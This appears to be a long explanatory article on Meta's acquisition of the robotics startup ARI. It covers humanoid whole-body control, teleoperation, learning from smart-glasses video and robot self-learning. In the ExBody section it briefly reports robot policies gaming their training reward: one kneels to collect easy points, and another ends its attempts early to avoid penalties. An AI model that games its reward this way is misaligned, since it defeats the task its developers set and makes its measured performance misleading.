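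But Meta may have wanted some of what the team had made. A year of deployments could have left ARI with trained models, recordings from real workplaces and software for running robots. Index.vn's summary mentions ARI's technology. According to Humanoid Guide, it is unclear whether Meta would use ARI's models as internal research tools or as the basis of future robots. Even if Meta discarded all the code, the people who wrote it would know which approaches had failed at customers' sites, and companies rarely publish that.

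SiliconANGLE suggests that Meta may have bought ARI for a different reason, to let people control humanoids remotely. In 2025 Xiaolong Wang gave a talk about a system that lets a person wearing a virtual-reality headset see through a humanoid's cameras, which turn with the wearer's head. Meta sells smart glasses with a built-in screen, the Meta Ray-Ban Display, which come with a wristband that responds to hand gestures. SiliconANGLE speculates that the glasses could show what a robot sees and that a future wristband could steer its arms.

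ARI's job advertisements give this idea more support than SiliconANGLE offered. In June 2025 a San Diego company called ARI, probably the same one, advertised for an engineer to build interfaces for "immersive robot control experiences" and remote deployment (*Software Development Engineer (Robotics)*, 2025). A later advertisement, Assured Robot Intelligence's *XR Application Engineer*, was for someone to build headset interfaces for "our teleoperation systems". (XR, or extended reality, covers virtual and augmented reality.) The engineer would have to minimise the delay between light entering the robot's camera and the operator seeing the picture. If a robot's hand is moving at half a metre a second and the picture is 0.2 seconds old, the hand is already 10 centimetres from where the operator sees it.

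ARI's work therefore included remote control. The later advertisement mentions safety-critical situations, which suggests that the remote control was for more than laboratory recordings. A person may have steered some of the robots in those "real-world deployments", at least when the policy got stuck. The advertisements don't confirm this, and operators could also have been recording demonstrations for training.

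Remote control is a weak explanation for why Meta bought the company, though. Xiaolong Wang wrote in his announcement that progress would come from "learning directly from human experience, not teleoperation alone", which leaves room for teleoperation but clearly presents it as insufficient. Pinto had gone further in his Rutgers talk in February, arguing that a decade of reliance on teleoperated data was "hitting a wall", according to the Bloustein School. Meta did not mention remote control in its statement, and the self-learning it did mention is meant to reduce a robot's dependence on people. If Meta had mainly wanted a new use for its glasses, putting the team with the people who make them would also have made more sense.

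The equipment is a poor match too. ARI's advertisement called for stereoscopic video, which sends a separate picture to each eye so that the operator can judge depth, and for software that would not depend on any one company's headsets. The Ray-Ban Display has a single built-in screen. Its wristband recognises gestures, which is enough to select from a menu, but steering a robot's hand takes a continuous stream of at least six numbers, three for the hand's position and three for its orientation. A virtual-reality headset with hand tracking can already supply these, and Meta sells one. SiliconANGLE did write that the wristband would have to be a future version, so its idea is possible, though far from what Meta was selling when it bought ARI.

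Meta's glasses fit the founders' plans better as cameras. Someone who wears a pair while washing dishes films the task from roughly where a humanoid's head camera would be, without anyone having to steer a robot.

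## Whole-body humanoid control: how it works and what ARI's founders had shown

A humanoid washing those dishes would have to keep its balance while leaning over the sink, lifting a wet plate and turning to the rack, whereas an arm bolted to the counter could do the same job without that risk of falling. Researchers treat whole-body control as a separate problem because every movement of a humanoid's arms also disturbs its legs.

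### Why the arms and legs have to move together

For balance, a robot's whole weight acts at one point, its centre of mass. The robot's support area covers the parts of its feet that touch the floor and the gap between them. A robot standing still on a level floor stays up only while its centre of mass is above this area. When it lifts a foot, the area shrinks to the sole of the other foot.

Suppose a 40 kg robot has its centre of mass directly over its ankles, and it takes a 2 kg load 0.6 metres in front of them. The centre of mass of the robot and load together moves forward by

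$$\Delta x = \frac{2 \times 0.6}{40 + 2} \approx 0.029 \text{ m}$$

or about 2.9 centimetres. If the feet extend 12 centimetres in front of the ankles, the load has used up about a quarter of the margin. The arms add to this. If they weigh 6 kg together and reaching moves their weight forward by 30 centimetres, the total shift is about 7 centimetres.

The body has to compensate. To cancel the effect of the load alone, a robot with a 20 kg torso could bend at the hips and ankles to move the torso back 6 centimetres. But the shoulders move back too, so the arms must reach 6 centimetres further to keep hold of the load.

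That calculation assumes the robot is still. If it is already swaying forwards, engineers often estimate where its weight is heading with

$$x_c = x + v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

where x is how far the centre of mass is in front of the ankles, v is its forward speed, h is its height above the floor and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At a height of 0.7 metres and a speed of 0.3 metres a second, the second term adds 8 centimetres. The 2.9 centimetres becomes nearly 11, close to the tips of the toes. Beyond them, the robot usually has to take a step to avoid falling.

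A leg controller that receives no information about the arms can react only after the body starts to tilt. The same problem arises when the robot is carrying nothing. According to *Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* (2026), changing the style of a robot's walk changes its footfalls, trunk posture and arm swing at once, so designers cannot just add gestures to an existing walk.

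### How a robot learns balance from human movement

Engineers can calculate balanced movements from the laws of mechanics, but this takes a precise model of the robot and a lot of computing. Many researchers now train a policy on recordings of people instead. ExBody, an early example, came from Xiaolong Wang's laboratory in San Diego. In *Expressive Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, Cheng, Ji and colleagues (2024) used it to make a Unitree H1 robot wave, dance and shake hands while walking. The H1 is about 1.8 metres tall and weighs 51.5 kg.

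They started with motion capture, which records how a person's joints move over time. Their 780 clips came to 3.7 hours, about two thirds of it walking. They left out most clips involving other people, heavy objects or rough ground because their method could not reproduce those interactions, which are common in housework.

The next step is retargeting, which converts the recorded movement into one the robot's body can perform. Animated figures in graphics research can have 69 degrees of freedom, but the H1 had 19. The three motors in each shoulder together work like a human ball joint, so the researchers could copy that rotation almost directly. Each elbow has one motor, so they kept only the rotation around its axis. Newer software such as *GMR* can retarget movements in real time for several kinds of humanoid.

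A retargeted movement may still be impossible for the robot. The joint angles can all be within range while the motors are too weak to produce the movement, or the robot would tip over halfway through. Reinforcement learning in simulation deals with this by letting the policy find movements that are close to the recording and also keep the robot up. A typical reward for tracking a reference motion is

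$$r_t = \sum_i w_i \exp\left(-k_i \left| x_i^{\text{ref}} - x_i \right|\right)$$

where each x is something to match, such as the joint angles, the position of a hand or the walking speed. The weight w sets how much it counts, and k sets how quickly the points fall as the error grows. In ExBody, the walking speed had a w of 6 and a k of 4. A robot that was 0.1 metres a second off its target speed earned 4 of the 6 points, and one that was 0.5 off earned 0.8. Matching the angles of the upper-body joints was worth up to 3 points.

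Cheng and colleagues had the robot's arms and torso follow recordings of a person, while the legs only had to produce the right speed and posture. When the researchers required the whole body to imitate the recordings, the score for speed fell from 319 to 246 and the score for matching upper-body position fell from 660 to 397. The robot took several steps to steady itself where the person had taken one.

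The training also produced some unwanted solutions. In one comparison, the researchers replaced the walking commands from the clips with random ones, and the policy learned to kneel immediately. Kneeling is very stable, and the robot could still earn points by moving its arms. In another, each attempt began from a default pose instead of a random moment in a recording. That policy learned to end its attempts almost at once, which kept it from collecting penalties.

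Developers prepare a policy for a real robot by varying the simulated physics during training. They may change the friction, the weight of the body parts or the delay before a motor responds, so that the policy cannot depend on one exact set of values. ExBody was trained on varied, difficult ground. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) also tested applying random forces to the simulated robot's hands, which can prepare it for loads like the one in the example. They transferred their policies to a real Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid, without further training, and it kept its balance when disturbed.

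Another difficulty is that a real robot has to infer its speed and height, which a simulator can report exactly. One solution is to train a "teacher" policy with the exact values, then train a "student" policy to reproduce the teacher's actions from the sensors a real robot has. In a later system from Xiaolong Wang's group, the student received the last 25 sets of joint and balance readings, which covered half a second at 50 sets a second. Several readings in a row can reveal a slow forward drift that a single reading would not.

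ExBody worked on a real H1 robot as well as in simulation. In ten-second tests of 14 movements, the robot's forward and sideways tilt averaged about 3 degrees, compared with 5 for a version of ExBody trained with an extra reward for lifelike movement. But the researchers reported that falls sometimes broke parts of the heavy, expensive robot, and they called for a protective and recovery system.

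### The fast controller and the slow model

ExBody could follow a given movement but could not choose one. Developers often leave that choice to a larger, slower model, as in *CLIFT*. Balance has to be handled by a separate, faster controller because a lean grows quickly if it isn't corrected. For a robot with its centre of mass 0.7 metres up, a small lean grows to about 4.5 times its size in 0.4 seconds, the time between plans in *Language-Forcing*. In 0.02 seconds it grows by only 8%, which is much easier to correct.

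In *MotionWAM* (2026), the slower model runs on a separate workstation with a powerful graphics card, and the G1's onboard controller requests movements from it over a network. The tasks include putting clothes in a washing machine and kicking a football into a goal. Running the model remotely is convenient in a laboratory, but a home robot that relied on it would need a fallback for when the connection fails.

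What the robot can do depends heavily on which commands the slow model can send, as *CLIFT*'s inability to crouch shows. He, Xiao and colleagues (2024), including Xiaolong Wang, built HOVER, a controller that accepts several kinds of command, such as walking speed or joint angles for work at a table. In *VioLA* (2026), the slow model outputs a compact code for body and hand movements, which two ready-made controllers turn into joint commands. The code is the same for people and robots, so the model can learn mostly from human recordings.

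### What Xiaolong Wang's group had built

The published work shows what Xiaolong Wang knows how to do, but not the system ARI built or the one Meta is using now. It is one founder's work, since Pinto is not an author of ExBody, HOVER or any of the papers on humanoid control and headsets described below.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024) developed *Open-TeleVision* after ExBody. It is probably the headset system Xiaolong Wang described in his 2025 talk. The operator wears an Apple Vision Pro, and the robot has a pair of cameras on its head. The robot copies the operator's arm and hand movements, updating 60 times a second. In one demonstration, an operator in Boston controlled a robot in San Diego, about 3,000 miles away.

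The robot's fingers differ in length and number of joints from a person's, so copying the joint angles would put the fingertips in the wrong places. At each moment the software instead finds the robot's joint angles q that minimise

$$\sum_i \left\| \alpha v_t^i - f_i(q_t) \right\|^2 + \beta \left\| q_t - q_{t-1} \right\|^2$$

Each v is an arrow on the operator's hand, for example from the wrist to a fingertip, and f gives the matching arrow on the robot's hand. Two of the seven arrows run from the thumb to the index and middle fingertips, because a pinch depends on the gap between thumb and finger. The factor α, which the researchers set to 1.1 for the H1's hands, allows for the difference in hand size. The second part of the formula discourages sudden jumps.

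The researchers used the recordings to train policies that worked without an operator. The H1 picked up 92% of the drinks cans it was sorting and put 88% in the right box. When the policy received a picture from only one of the two cameras, the robot picked up 46%. Four graduate students also tried operating the robot, and sorted the cans in an average of 66 seconds with a picture for each eye and 91 seconds with a single picture. It was a very small study, but it helps explain why ARI's job advertisement asked for stereoscopic video.

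Open-TeleVision did not use the robot's legs and gave the operator no sense of touch. By 2026 other groups had headset systems that also controlled the legs. The system in *OpenHLM* (2026) tracks the operator's head, hands and legs with five devices and retargets the whole movement to a G1.

Xiaolong Wang's group combined remote control and balance in *AMO* (Adaptive Motion Optimization), which appeared in May 2025, the month he co-founded ARI. *AMO* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) let the upper layer control the torso's height, tilt and rotation as well as the walking speed, so a G1 could crouch, bend to the floor and lean towards a shelf.

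Human recordings contain few examples of such poses, so the researchers calculated them. For random combinations of arm positions and torso commands, a program searched for leg positions with the lowest total cost

$$C = C_{\text{posture}} + C_{\text{effort}} + C_{\text{balance}} + C_{\text{torso}} + C_{\text{height}}$$

The first two terms discourage extreme postures and large motor effort. The third penalises a misplaced centre of mass, and the last two penalise errors in the torso's angle and height. This search is too slow to run while a robot is moving, so the researchers trained a small network on its results to suggest leg positions almost instantly. A policy trained by reinforcement learning used these suggestions to move the legs and waist.

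In tests, the robot could bend forward by 90 degrees, compared with 30 using only its waist motors and 27 with ExBody2, the group's earlier system. Its standing height was off by an average of 1.5 centimetres, compared with 11.7 without the network's output. The policy could also lower the body to 0.4 metres, although it was trained only on heights between 0.5 and 0.8. The whole remote-control system could run on the robot's own computer at 50 steps a second.

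Performance was less consistent when the robot worked alone. After 50 demonstrations of each task, it picked up a bottle to throw away in 7 of 10 attempts and got it into the bin in all 10 tests of that stage. It picked up a paper bag in 8 of 10 attempts, moved it in 8 of 10 and put it down in 9 of 10. If success at each stage was independent, it would complete the whole bag task about 58% of the time. The robot also used a separate policy for each task, which was far from the general-purpose agent Xiaolong Wang later said ARI wanted to train.

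AMO still did not fully coordinate the robot's arms and legs. The leg policy received the positions of the arm joints, but the arms received no information about the robot's balance. Li and colleagues pointed out that people use their arms to steady themselves, which the robot could not do. The robot also had no sensor for the weight in its hands, so it would have had to infer the 2 kg load from how its joints sagged and its body began to tilt.

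A month later, *GMT* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) presented a single policy that could follow many kinds of human movement, including running, kung fu and high kicks. The team trained the policy more on movements it performed poorly, and different parts of the network could specialise in different movements. In April 2026, just before the sale to Meta, Xiaolong Wang and Xuxin Cheng published work on robot arms, which did not involve balance. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (Yan, Gongye and colleagues, 2026) described a method that let a person take over when a policy was going wrong and used the corrections to retrain it.

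Meta had several connections to this research before it bought ARI. Gifts from Meta, Amazon and Qualcomm helped fund AMO. An earlier list of Xiaolong Wang's papers includes one on world models for humanoid control, written with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Another paper, *Humanoid Policy ~ Human Policy*, has Jian Zhang as a co-author, presumably the Apple researcher who moved to Meta Robotics Studio in September 2025. Some people at the Studio probably knew the group's methods well before the deal.

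### How the field had moved on by late 2026

ExBody's 3.7 hours of movement data is small by current standards. *SONIC* (2025) showed that using a larger model, more recordings and more computing produced a controller with natural and robust whole-body movements. In *Humanoid Generative Pre-Training for Zero-Shot Motion Tracking*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2 billion frames. At 50 frames a second, that would be about 11,000 hours, about 3,000 times as much as ExBody used.

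Researchers elsewhere have begun to use SONIC as a ready-made lower layer. In *EgoAlign* (2026), for example, it controls a G1 that picks up a basket, carries it about 10 metres and puts it on a table. Teams that can reuse a good balance controller have less need for specialists to train one from scratch. The ARI team's experience may therefore be more valuable for connecting such a controller to a robot's hands and to a large model than for training a new one.

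*GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (2026) reports one of the best tracking results, following 96.3% of test movements successfully with an average position error of 7.7 centimetres. The system also performed squat jumps, high kicks and low tai chi stances on a real G1. That error hardly matters in a dance, but a hand 7.7 centimetres out of place would miss a cup, so something still has to guide the hand over the last few centimetres.

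Two other projects are relevant to Meta's plan to license software to many robot makers. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) used one controller on several real humanoids, but they all had to accept the same simple set of commands, which ruled out more expressive movement. *MimicAll* (2026) trained a policy on 4,096 body variants from 16 families of humanoid, with a description of each body as part of the input. The policy followed movements for 30 seconds in 98.3% of tests on bodies it had trained on and 93.5% of tests on new variants from the same families. A new manufacturer's robot could differ more than those variants did, so Meta would still need its "specs".

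*Workhorse* (2026) probably has the most impressive physical demonstrations. A real G1 carries boxes to a shelf, stays on its feet while a person pushes and kicks it, and catches a thrown box that is in the air for about half a second. This goes well beyond the slow, deliberate tasks in AMO. But the researchers measured success rates only in simulation, so how often the real robot drops the box is unknown.

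### What is still unreliable

A robot can follow a movement accurately and still handle objects badly. *GRAIL* (2026) compared several controllers on tasks such as lifting and carrying. Unmodified SONIC followed the body movements best but had the lowest success rate with the objects. A recording may put the hands a centimetre outside a box, and a robot that copies it perfectly will never touch the box. Keeping balance is also difficult when contact begins or ends, because the forces on the body change suddenly. *Extreme-RGMT* (2026) identifies movements with such changes as a key challenge for general-purpose controllers.

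Touch data can help, as Bosworth expected. *DexHLM* (2026) used touch measurements to correct recordings of people handling objects. In simulation, policies trained on the corrected recordings succeeded with 31 of 50 movements, compared with 14 for policies trained on the originals.

Most of the heavy-load results involve pushing. The *Workhorse* robot moves a 14 kg suitcase, but the suitcase has wheels. A simulated G1 in *Sumo* (2026) pushed a 16.5 kg chair to its target in all 10 attempts and a 10 kg table in 8 of 10. Lifting makes it harder to balance. If the 40 kg robot from the earlier example held a 14 kg suitcase 0.6 metres in front of its ankles, the centre of mass would move forward by almost 16 centimetres, past the toes. The robot would have to hold the suitcase much closer or lean back a long way.

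Recovery from falls has improved since ExBody, and *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* can get a robot back up. In a home, though, recovery may come too late, because a 40 kg machine can hurt someone or break furniture on the way down. Recovery tests show whether the robot can carry on working, but they don't measure whether it can avoid falling on a child.

A robot that stays upright can still be dangerous to touch. According to *Compliant GMT* (2026), training rewards controllers for following recordings rigidly, so they can behave unsafely when something disturbs them. Each motor acts like a spring that pulls its joint towards a target angle. Suppose a person grips a robot's arm half a metre from the shoulder and holds it half a radian (about 29 degrees) away from its target. With a stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian, the arm pushes back with about 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20 kg object.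 With a stiffness of 40, it pushes back with about 40 newtons.

*Compliant GMT* makes an existing controller yield by adding a second network that adjusts the target movement using recent joint readings. But a softer arm also sags more under a load. At a stiffness of 40, a 2 kg load half a metre from the shoulder would pull a horizontal arm down by about 14 degrees unless the controller aimed higher to compensate. A home robot has to give way when a child pushes its arm down but hold firm under the weight of a full saucepan, and the joint readings may look much alike at first.

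## Learning from human experience instead of remote control alone

A robot can practise balancing in simulation, but it needs examples of people cooking to learn what to do with a saucepan. ARI's founders hoped to get many of those examples from people who were not operating a robot. Xiaolong Wang's announcement of the sale ruled out relying on "teleoperation alone". Waters reports that Wang also expected the general-purpose agent to be humanoid. A humanoid body suits this approach because the more a robot's body resembles a person's, the more of a person's movement it can copy.

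### What "actionable tokens" could mean

Pinto described the idea as human experience condensed into "actionable tokens". The phrase has no settled meaning in robotics, so any explanation of it is partly guesswork.

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the same kind of model can handle movement once a program has divided the movement into tokens. A common method, described by Physical Intelligence, the startup behind π0.5, is to divide each joint's range into bins and record the joint's bin at every step. This is passable for simple behaviour but soon fails as behaviour becomes more complex. One reason is probably the number of tokens. *EgoVLA* (Yang, Yu et al., 2025) describes each hand with 24 numbers and predicts 30 steps for every second of movement. With one token per number, a second of two-handed work would take 1,440 tokens, most of them nearly identical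 to those from the previous step.

Condensing human experience would mean representing it with fewer units that each hold more information. *UniT* learns a set of codes that people and humanoids share. Its model is trained to predict the camera's view from the movement and the movement from the view, so each code comes to represent a movement's effect instead of particular joint angles. *HumanEgo* (2026) uses tokens that record where each hand and object is relative to the others.

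The best clue to what Pinto meant is a paper he wrote with twelve researchers at Meta about six months before Meta bought ARI. *Dexterity from Smart Lenses* (Guzey, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reduces a scene to 500 points on the objects and the five fingertips of one hand. The last second of each point's path becomes one token. The model predicts where the fingertips should go next, and a robot can act on that prediction. ARI may have used a quite different method.

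### From a pair of glasses to a robot's hand

The demonstrator puts on the glasses and does the task. Guzey and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations in about 10 minutes, using any handy surface. They used Aria Gen 2, research glasses from Meta with a colour camera at the front and four more cameras around the frame to track the wearer's head and hands.

Software then works out where everything is in three dimensions. The glasses supply the hand positions. For the objects, one vision model finds, say, the toaster from a written description, and another follows points on it through the video. A third compares the pictures from two front cameras to get the distance

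$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is how far the object shifts from one picture to the other. If f is 400 pixels and the cameras are 12 centimetres apart, a shift of 96 pixels puts a cup half a metre away. Misjudging the shift by two pixels moves the cup by about a centimetre.

*EgoZero* (Liu, Adeniji and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project from Pinto's group, used Aria glasses whose camera views overlapped too little for this. It instead compared views of the same point as the wearer's head moved. This method works only while the object stays still, so the policy has the position of a slice of bread before the hand picks it up but cannot track it afterwards.

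The recordings must also match the robot's surroundings, because people work at tables of different heights and face different ways. Guzey and colleagues had a person do the task once more at the robot's own table, in view of its cameras, which took less than a minute. The software shifts and turns every earlier recording until it lines up with this one. The policy then learns

$$\hat{F}_{t:t+30} = \pi\left(F_{t-10:t},\, O_{t-10:t}\right)$$

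where F is the fingertip positions, O is the object points and each step is a tenth of a second. It looks back one second and predicts three. Training shrinks the squared distance between the predicted fingertips and the demonstrator's. On the robot, another program finds the joint angles that put metal fingertips where the policy wants them.

Points look much the same whether the hand is human or robotic, but a model that works from pictures has to cope with the difference. *HumanEgo* paints the human arm out of the video and draws a gripper in its place. Xiaolong Wang's group tried to change the model instead. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *In-N-On*, found that a small network could identify from their model's internal signals, every time, whether the input showed a person or a robot. The model could therefore keep what it learned from people separate from how it controlled a robot.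 The researchers added a training penalty for signals that revealed the difference, and successes on a pouring task rose from 3 to 5 out of 20, too small a change to prove much.

People also move faster than robots, so in *Humanoid Policy ~ Human Policy*, Xiaolong Wang's group slowed the human movements to a quarter of their speed. In one small test, the robot grasped an object in 4 of 10 attempts with this adjustment and 1 of 10 without it.

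### What the recording leaves out

A camera can show fingers on a glass but not how hard they press, which is what Bosworth thought robots most needed to learn. Guzey and colleagues worked around this in grasping tasks by making the robot close its fingers further whenever the policy put the thumb within 5 centimetres of another finger. This is enough to pick up a toy, but the rule is the same for a paper cup and a wooden block. The researchers suggest adding gloves that estimate force, or sensors that read muscle signals. Meta's wristband for the Ray-Ban Display reads muscle signals to recognise gestures, but measuring grip force is harder.

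Glasses also can't film fingers that are out of sight. In Bosworth's other example, fetching keys from a jeans pocket, a recording would show the wrist but not the fingers.

Differences between hands matter too. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) trained models on first-person video and tested them on a human-like robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. When the training data described only the wrist, the robot gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Including the finger joints gave the most consistent results. The method also raised the success rate of a Unitree G1 with a three-fingered hand by more than 30 percentage points on two tasks. But how much of the gain depends on a human-like hand is an open question, according to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026).

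The founders' method favours a hand like the demonstrator's, which could cause some friction inside Meta. Bosworth wanted a simpler hand, ideally with two thumbs, and no recordings of people show how to use a second thumb on the same hand.

Most of this work also leaves out the rest of the body. In *Humanoid Policy ~ Human Policy*, demonstrators sat upright because the robot couldn't copy the way people lean and shift as they reach. With natural body movement in the recordings, the robot succeeded in 18 of 40 grasping attempts instead of 21. A humanoid with whole-body control would need the movement those demonstrators suppressed. *EgoHumanoid-V2* (2026) partly addresses this. Its demonstrators wear a neck-mounted camera and body trackers, and software turns their movements into commands for SONIC, the balance controller. The policy needs no robot demonstrations of the task it is learning.

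### What the experiments found

On Pinto's side, Liu and colleagues trained a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper on seven tasks. They used no recordings of robots, only 100 human demonstrations of each task, or about 20 minutes of recording. The arm succeeded in 74 of 105 attempts, ranging from 13 of 15 at opening an oven door to 9 of 15 at putting a book on a shelf. A policy trained on images instead of points failed every time. Hand positions were off by 1 to 2 centimetres, which ruled out precise work.

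Guzey and colleagues moved on to a five-fingered hand and nine tasks, with an average of 15 minutes of human video. The robot pressed a toaster's lever and picked up a toy in 86% of attempts, and opened a drawer in 11 of 15. Without the minute of recording at the robot's table, the success rate on the toaster and the toy was zero. The policies also performed poorly when a new object differed much in shape and weight, such as a popcorn packet in place of the toy. Each policy does only one task, with one arm at a table.

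Xiaolong Wang's group aimed for broader policies and still trained on some robot data. Yang and colleagues tested a simulated H1 on 12 tasks. A model trained only on human video failed at all of them. A model trained on both human video and 100 robot demonstrations per task completed 46% of the longer tasks in familiar surroundings and 29% in unfamiliar ones. Without the human video, the figures were 27% and 11%.

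The same pattern appeared on real humanoids. Cai and colleagues assembled over 1,000 hours of first-person recordings, mostly of people, and added more than 20 hours of people and robots doing the test tasks. In 30 of 30 attempts, the robot picked out objects that had never appeared in its robot data, compared with 15 of 30 when the researchers removed the human recordings. It also learned to pick up mozzarella for a burger, although that ingredient appeared only in the human data. But it could not learn a completely new behaviour from people alone, at least with that amount of data.

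More data may change the answer. Zheng and colleagues used 20,854 hours of human video, about 20 times as much. The robot's average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. The model's error in predicting human hand movement followed

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D$$

where D is the amount of video. The researchers give D in hours, but the error would then fall below zero at about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. D is presumably in thousands of hours. On that reading each doubling of the video cuts the error by about 0.002, so the hundredth thousand hours helps far less than the first.

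*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports a similar trend from a separate experiment. The researchers kept the robot data and the number of training steps fixed while raising the amount of human video from zero to 7,831 hours in four increments. Success on four real tasks rose with each increase. This is good evidence for the founders' claim about scaling. However, both projects also trained on robot demonstrations of each test task, and Zheng and colleagues' main robot didn't move its base or torso.

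### An hour of recording against an hour of remote control

*Humanoid Policy ~ Human Policy* gives the clearest comparison of the effort required for human recording and teleoperation, measured in time. Recording a grasp, including resetting the scene, took 4.1 seconds for a person wearing a headset and 19.7 seconds by teleoperation. For pouring, the times were 4.9 and 37.3 seconds. The human recordings also need no robot and nobody to supervise it. One of the recording kits, a headset with an added camera, cost under $700.

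The human examples were useful mainly because they added variety. Adding them raised the robot's successes from 42 to 49 out of 60 in settings like those in its robot data. In new settings, with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or positions, successes rose from 59 to 101 out of 170.

A robot demonstration can still be worth many human ones. When Yang and colleagues halved the robot demonstrations, success on the longer tasks fell from 46% to 7%. Removing all the human video instead lowered it only to 27%. Going by the lengths they report, the missing robot demonstrations contained less than three hours of movement, while the human training set contained roughly 46 hours.

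Zheng and colleagues, using a much larger collection, found something closer to the reverse. Before learning the test tasks, one model trained on the human video and another on a small, carefully matched set of about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. The first did better on most tasks, and a model trained on both did best. That model could then learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, succeeding 88% of the time. Models missing either dataset failed. No fixed number of human hours equals an hour of robot data, and a little robot data seems to make a lot of human data usable.

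### Would Meta's glasses give it an advantage?

Meta sells glasses with cameras, and its researchers have taught a robot from recordings made with glasses. The glasses it sells could give Meta a supply of robot data that its rivals lack, but only if it had suitable recordings, permission to use them and good enough hand tracking, and if the skills carried over to robots.

Whether customers' recordings would be suitable is uncertain. In the studies, demonstrators wore research glasses to perform set tasks, whereas customers may be more likely to film a birthday than household chores. Cai and colleagues distinguish casual recordings from recordings of the task the robot will do, and think the casual kind may only be useful for giving a model its general grounding. However, most of the video that Zheng and colleagues used came from ordinary homes, shops and workshops, and was still valuable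 in bulk. If 10,000 owners each contributed 10 minutes of useful handwork video a day, they would match the size of that collection in under two weeks.

The least supported premise is that Meta would have permission to train robots on customers' recordings. The robot experiments don't test this, because their demonstrators knew what they were recording for. They also don't show that Meta trains robots on such recordings. Someone who films a recipe for a friend hasn't agreed to teach a robot to cook, and European data protection law generally ties a company's use of personal data to the purpose it was collected for. The wearer also can't consent for everyone else in the room, and glasses in a kitchen would film children, visitors and the letters on the table. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, cites research on how bystanders feel about being recorded and on technologies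 that might protect them.

Pinto's approach could reduce the privacy problem. A policy that learns from fingertips and object points does not need faces, so a company could in principle extract the points and delete the video. This is much harder with the large models from Zheng and colleagues and from Xiaolong Wang's group, because they learn from the images themselves.

The evidence on hand tracking is better. Aria's hand tracking was good enough for opening ovens and drawers, and Cai and colleagues used Aria glasses for some of their recordings. Zheng and colleagues got useful training data from ordinary head-camera video with noisy estimates of the hands, but they also included 829 hours of more accurate recordings from Apple's Vision Pro headset to stabilise the training. None of this establishes that a consumer model of Meta's glasses could track hands as well as the research model.

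In the experiments, skills did carry over to robots, though usually with some robot data and mostly in tabletop tasks. For Meta to have an advantage, rivals would also have to be unable to get similar recordings, but they already can. Nvidia's 20,854 hours of recordings did not require a glasses business. *HumanCOIN* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, presents a dataset of 12,500 hours. A company can pay people to wear cameras at work, which also makes consent simpler. Meta's clearest advantage for now is probably its experience in building and using the recording equipment.

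### What the other sources of data are good for

Teleoperated demonstrations contain only movements the robot's body can perform, so they are a natural way to connect human experience to a particular machine. *EgoHumanoid* (2026) proposes collecting a modest number of robot demonstrations in the laboratory, then adding human demonstrations from many different places.

Robot data may help models make better use of human video. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence said that transfer from human videos to robot tasks emerges as robot foundation models scale. If so, a company that gave up teleoperation early might get less from its recordings of people.

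Simulation can fill in some of what glasses miss. A human recording contains no robot joint readings, which many policies expect as input. *HuGe* (2026) gets substitutes from simulation, and *EgoHumanoid-V2* produces them by running the human movement through a robot controller. A simulator can also provide the force at every contact, though only as accurately as it models the objects. Even researchers who have seen human video scale well are pursuing other sources of data. Letian Fu, who worked on the Nvidia study, made synthetic data a main subject of a Berkeley dissertation (*Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, 2026).

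A world model, such as the one Bosworth wanted for hands, can learn from human video without having to copy the person's movement. It can learn what happens to a cup when a hand tips it, and the same thing happens when the hand is a robot's. The codes in *UniT* are meant for world models as well as policies.

More human video may not solve imitation learning's problem with unfamiliar situations, because a competent person rarely fumbles a plate the way a robot does. The robot has to make those mistakes itself before an operator can correct them.

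## Self-learning: robots that improve through their own practice

A robot can improve its policy by learning from its mistakes even when no operator corrects them, as long as something records which attempts worked. Meta did not define "self-learning" when it gave the ARI team its job, and at least three kinds of work would fit the term.

### Three things Meta could have meant

Reinforcement learning in simulation is the kind of self-learning that takes the fewest resources, and many humanoid controllers already learn to balance this way. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) presents a recipe that cuts the training to about 15 minutes. If Meta meant only learning in simulation, the ARI team would be refining a standard method.

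Trial and error on a real robot is much slower than in simulation, but it avoids errors in the simulated physics, such as a shirt that creases in the wrong places.

A company can also improve its robots using records from a whole fleet. The robots send in records of their successes and failures at ordinary work, a central computer trains a shared policy on them, and every robot receives the new version. ARI's customer deployments could have produced such records. SiliconANGLE defines self-learning as trial and error, which fits practice in simulation or on a real robot better than it fits a fleet doing its ordinary work.

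### Why imitation falls short

Suppose a chore has ten steps, and the robot gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

A robot that is 99% reliable at each step of a ten-step task will finish the task about 90% of the time. If it unloaded the dishwasher daily at that rate, it would fail about three times a month. To finish 99% of the time, it would need to be about 99.9% reliable at each step. When Physical Intelligence announced a method for robot practice in *π∗0.6* (2025), it wrote that demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

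Real steps are not independent, because one small error takes the robot into situations its demonstrations never covered, where it is more likely to make another. In the worst case, the robot never recovers from its first error. With a small chance ε of a first error at each of T movements, the expected number of wrong movements is then roughly

$$\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

as long as εT is small. For an ε of 0.001 and 100 movements, that is about 5, compared with 0.1 if the robot recovered immediately each time.

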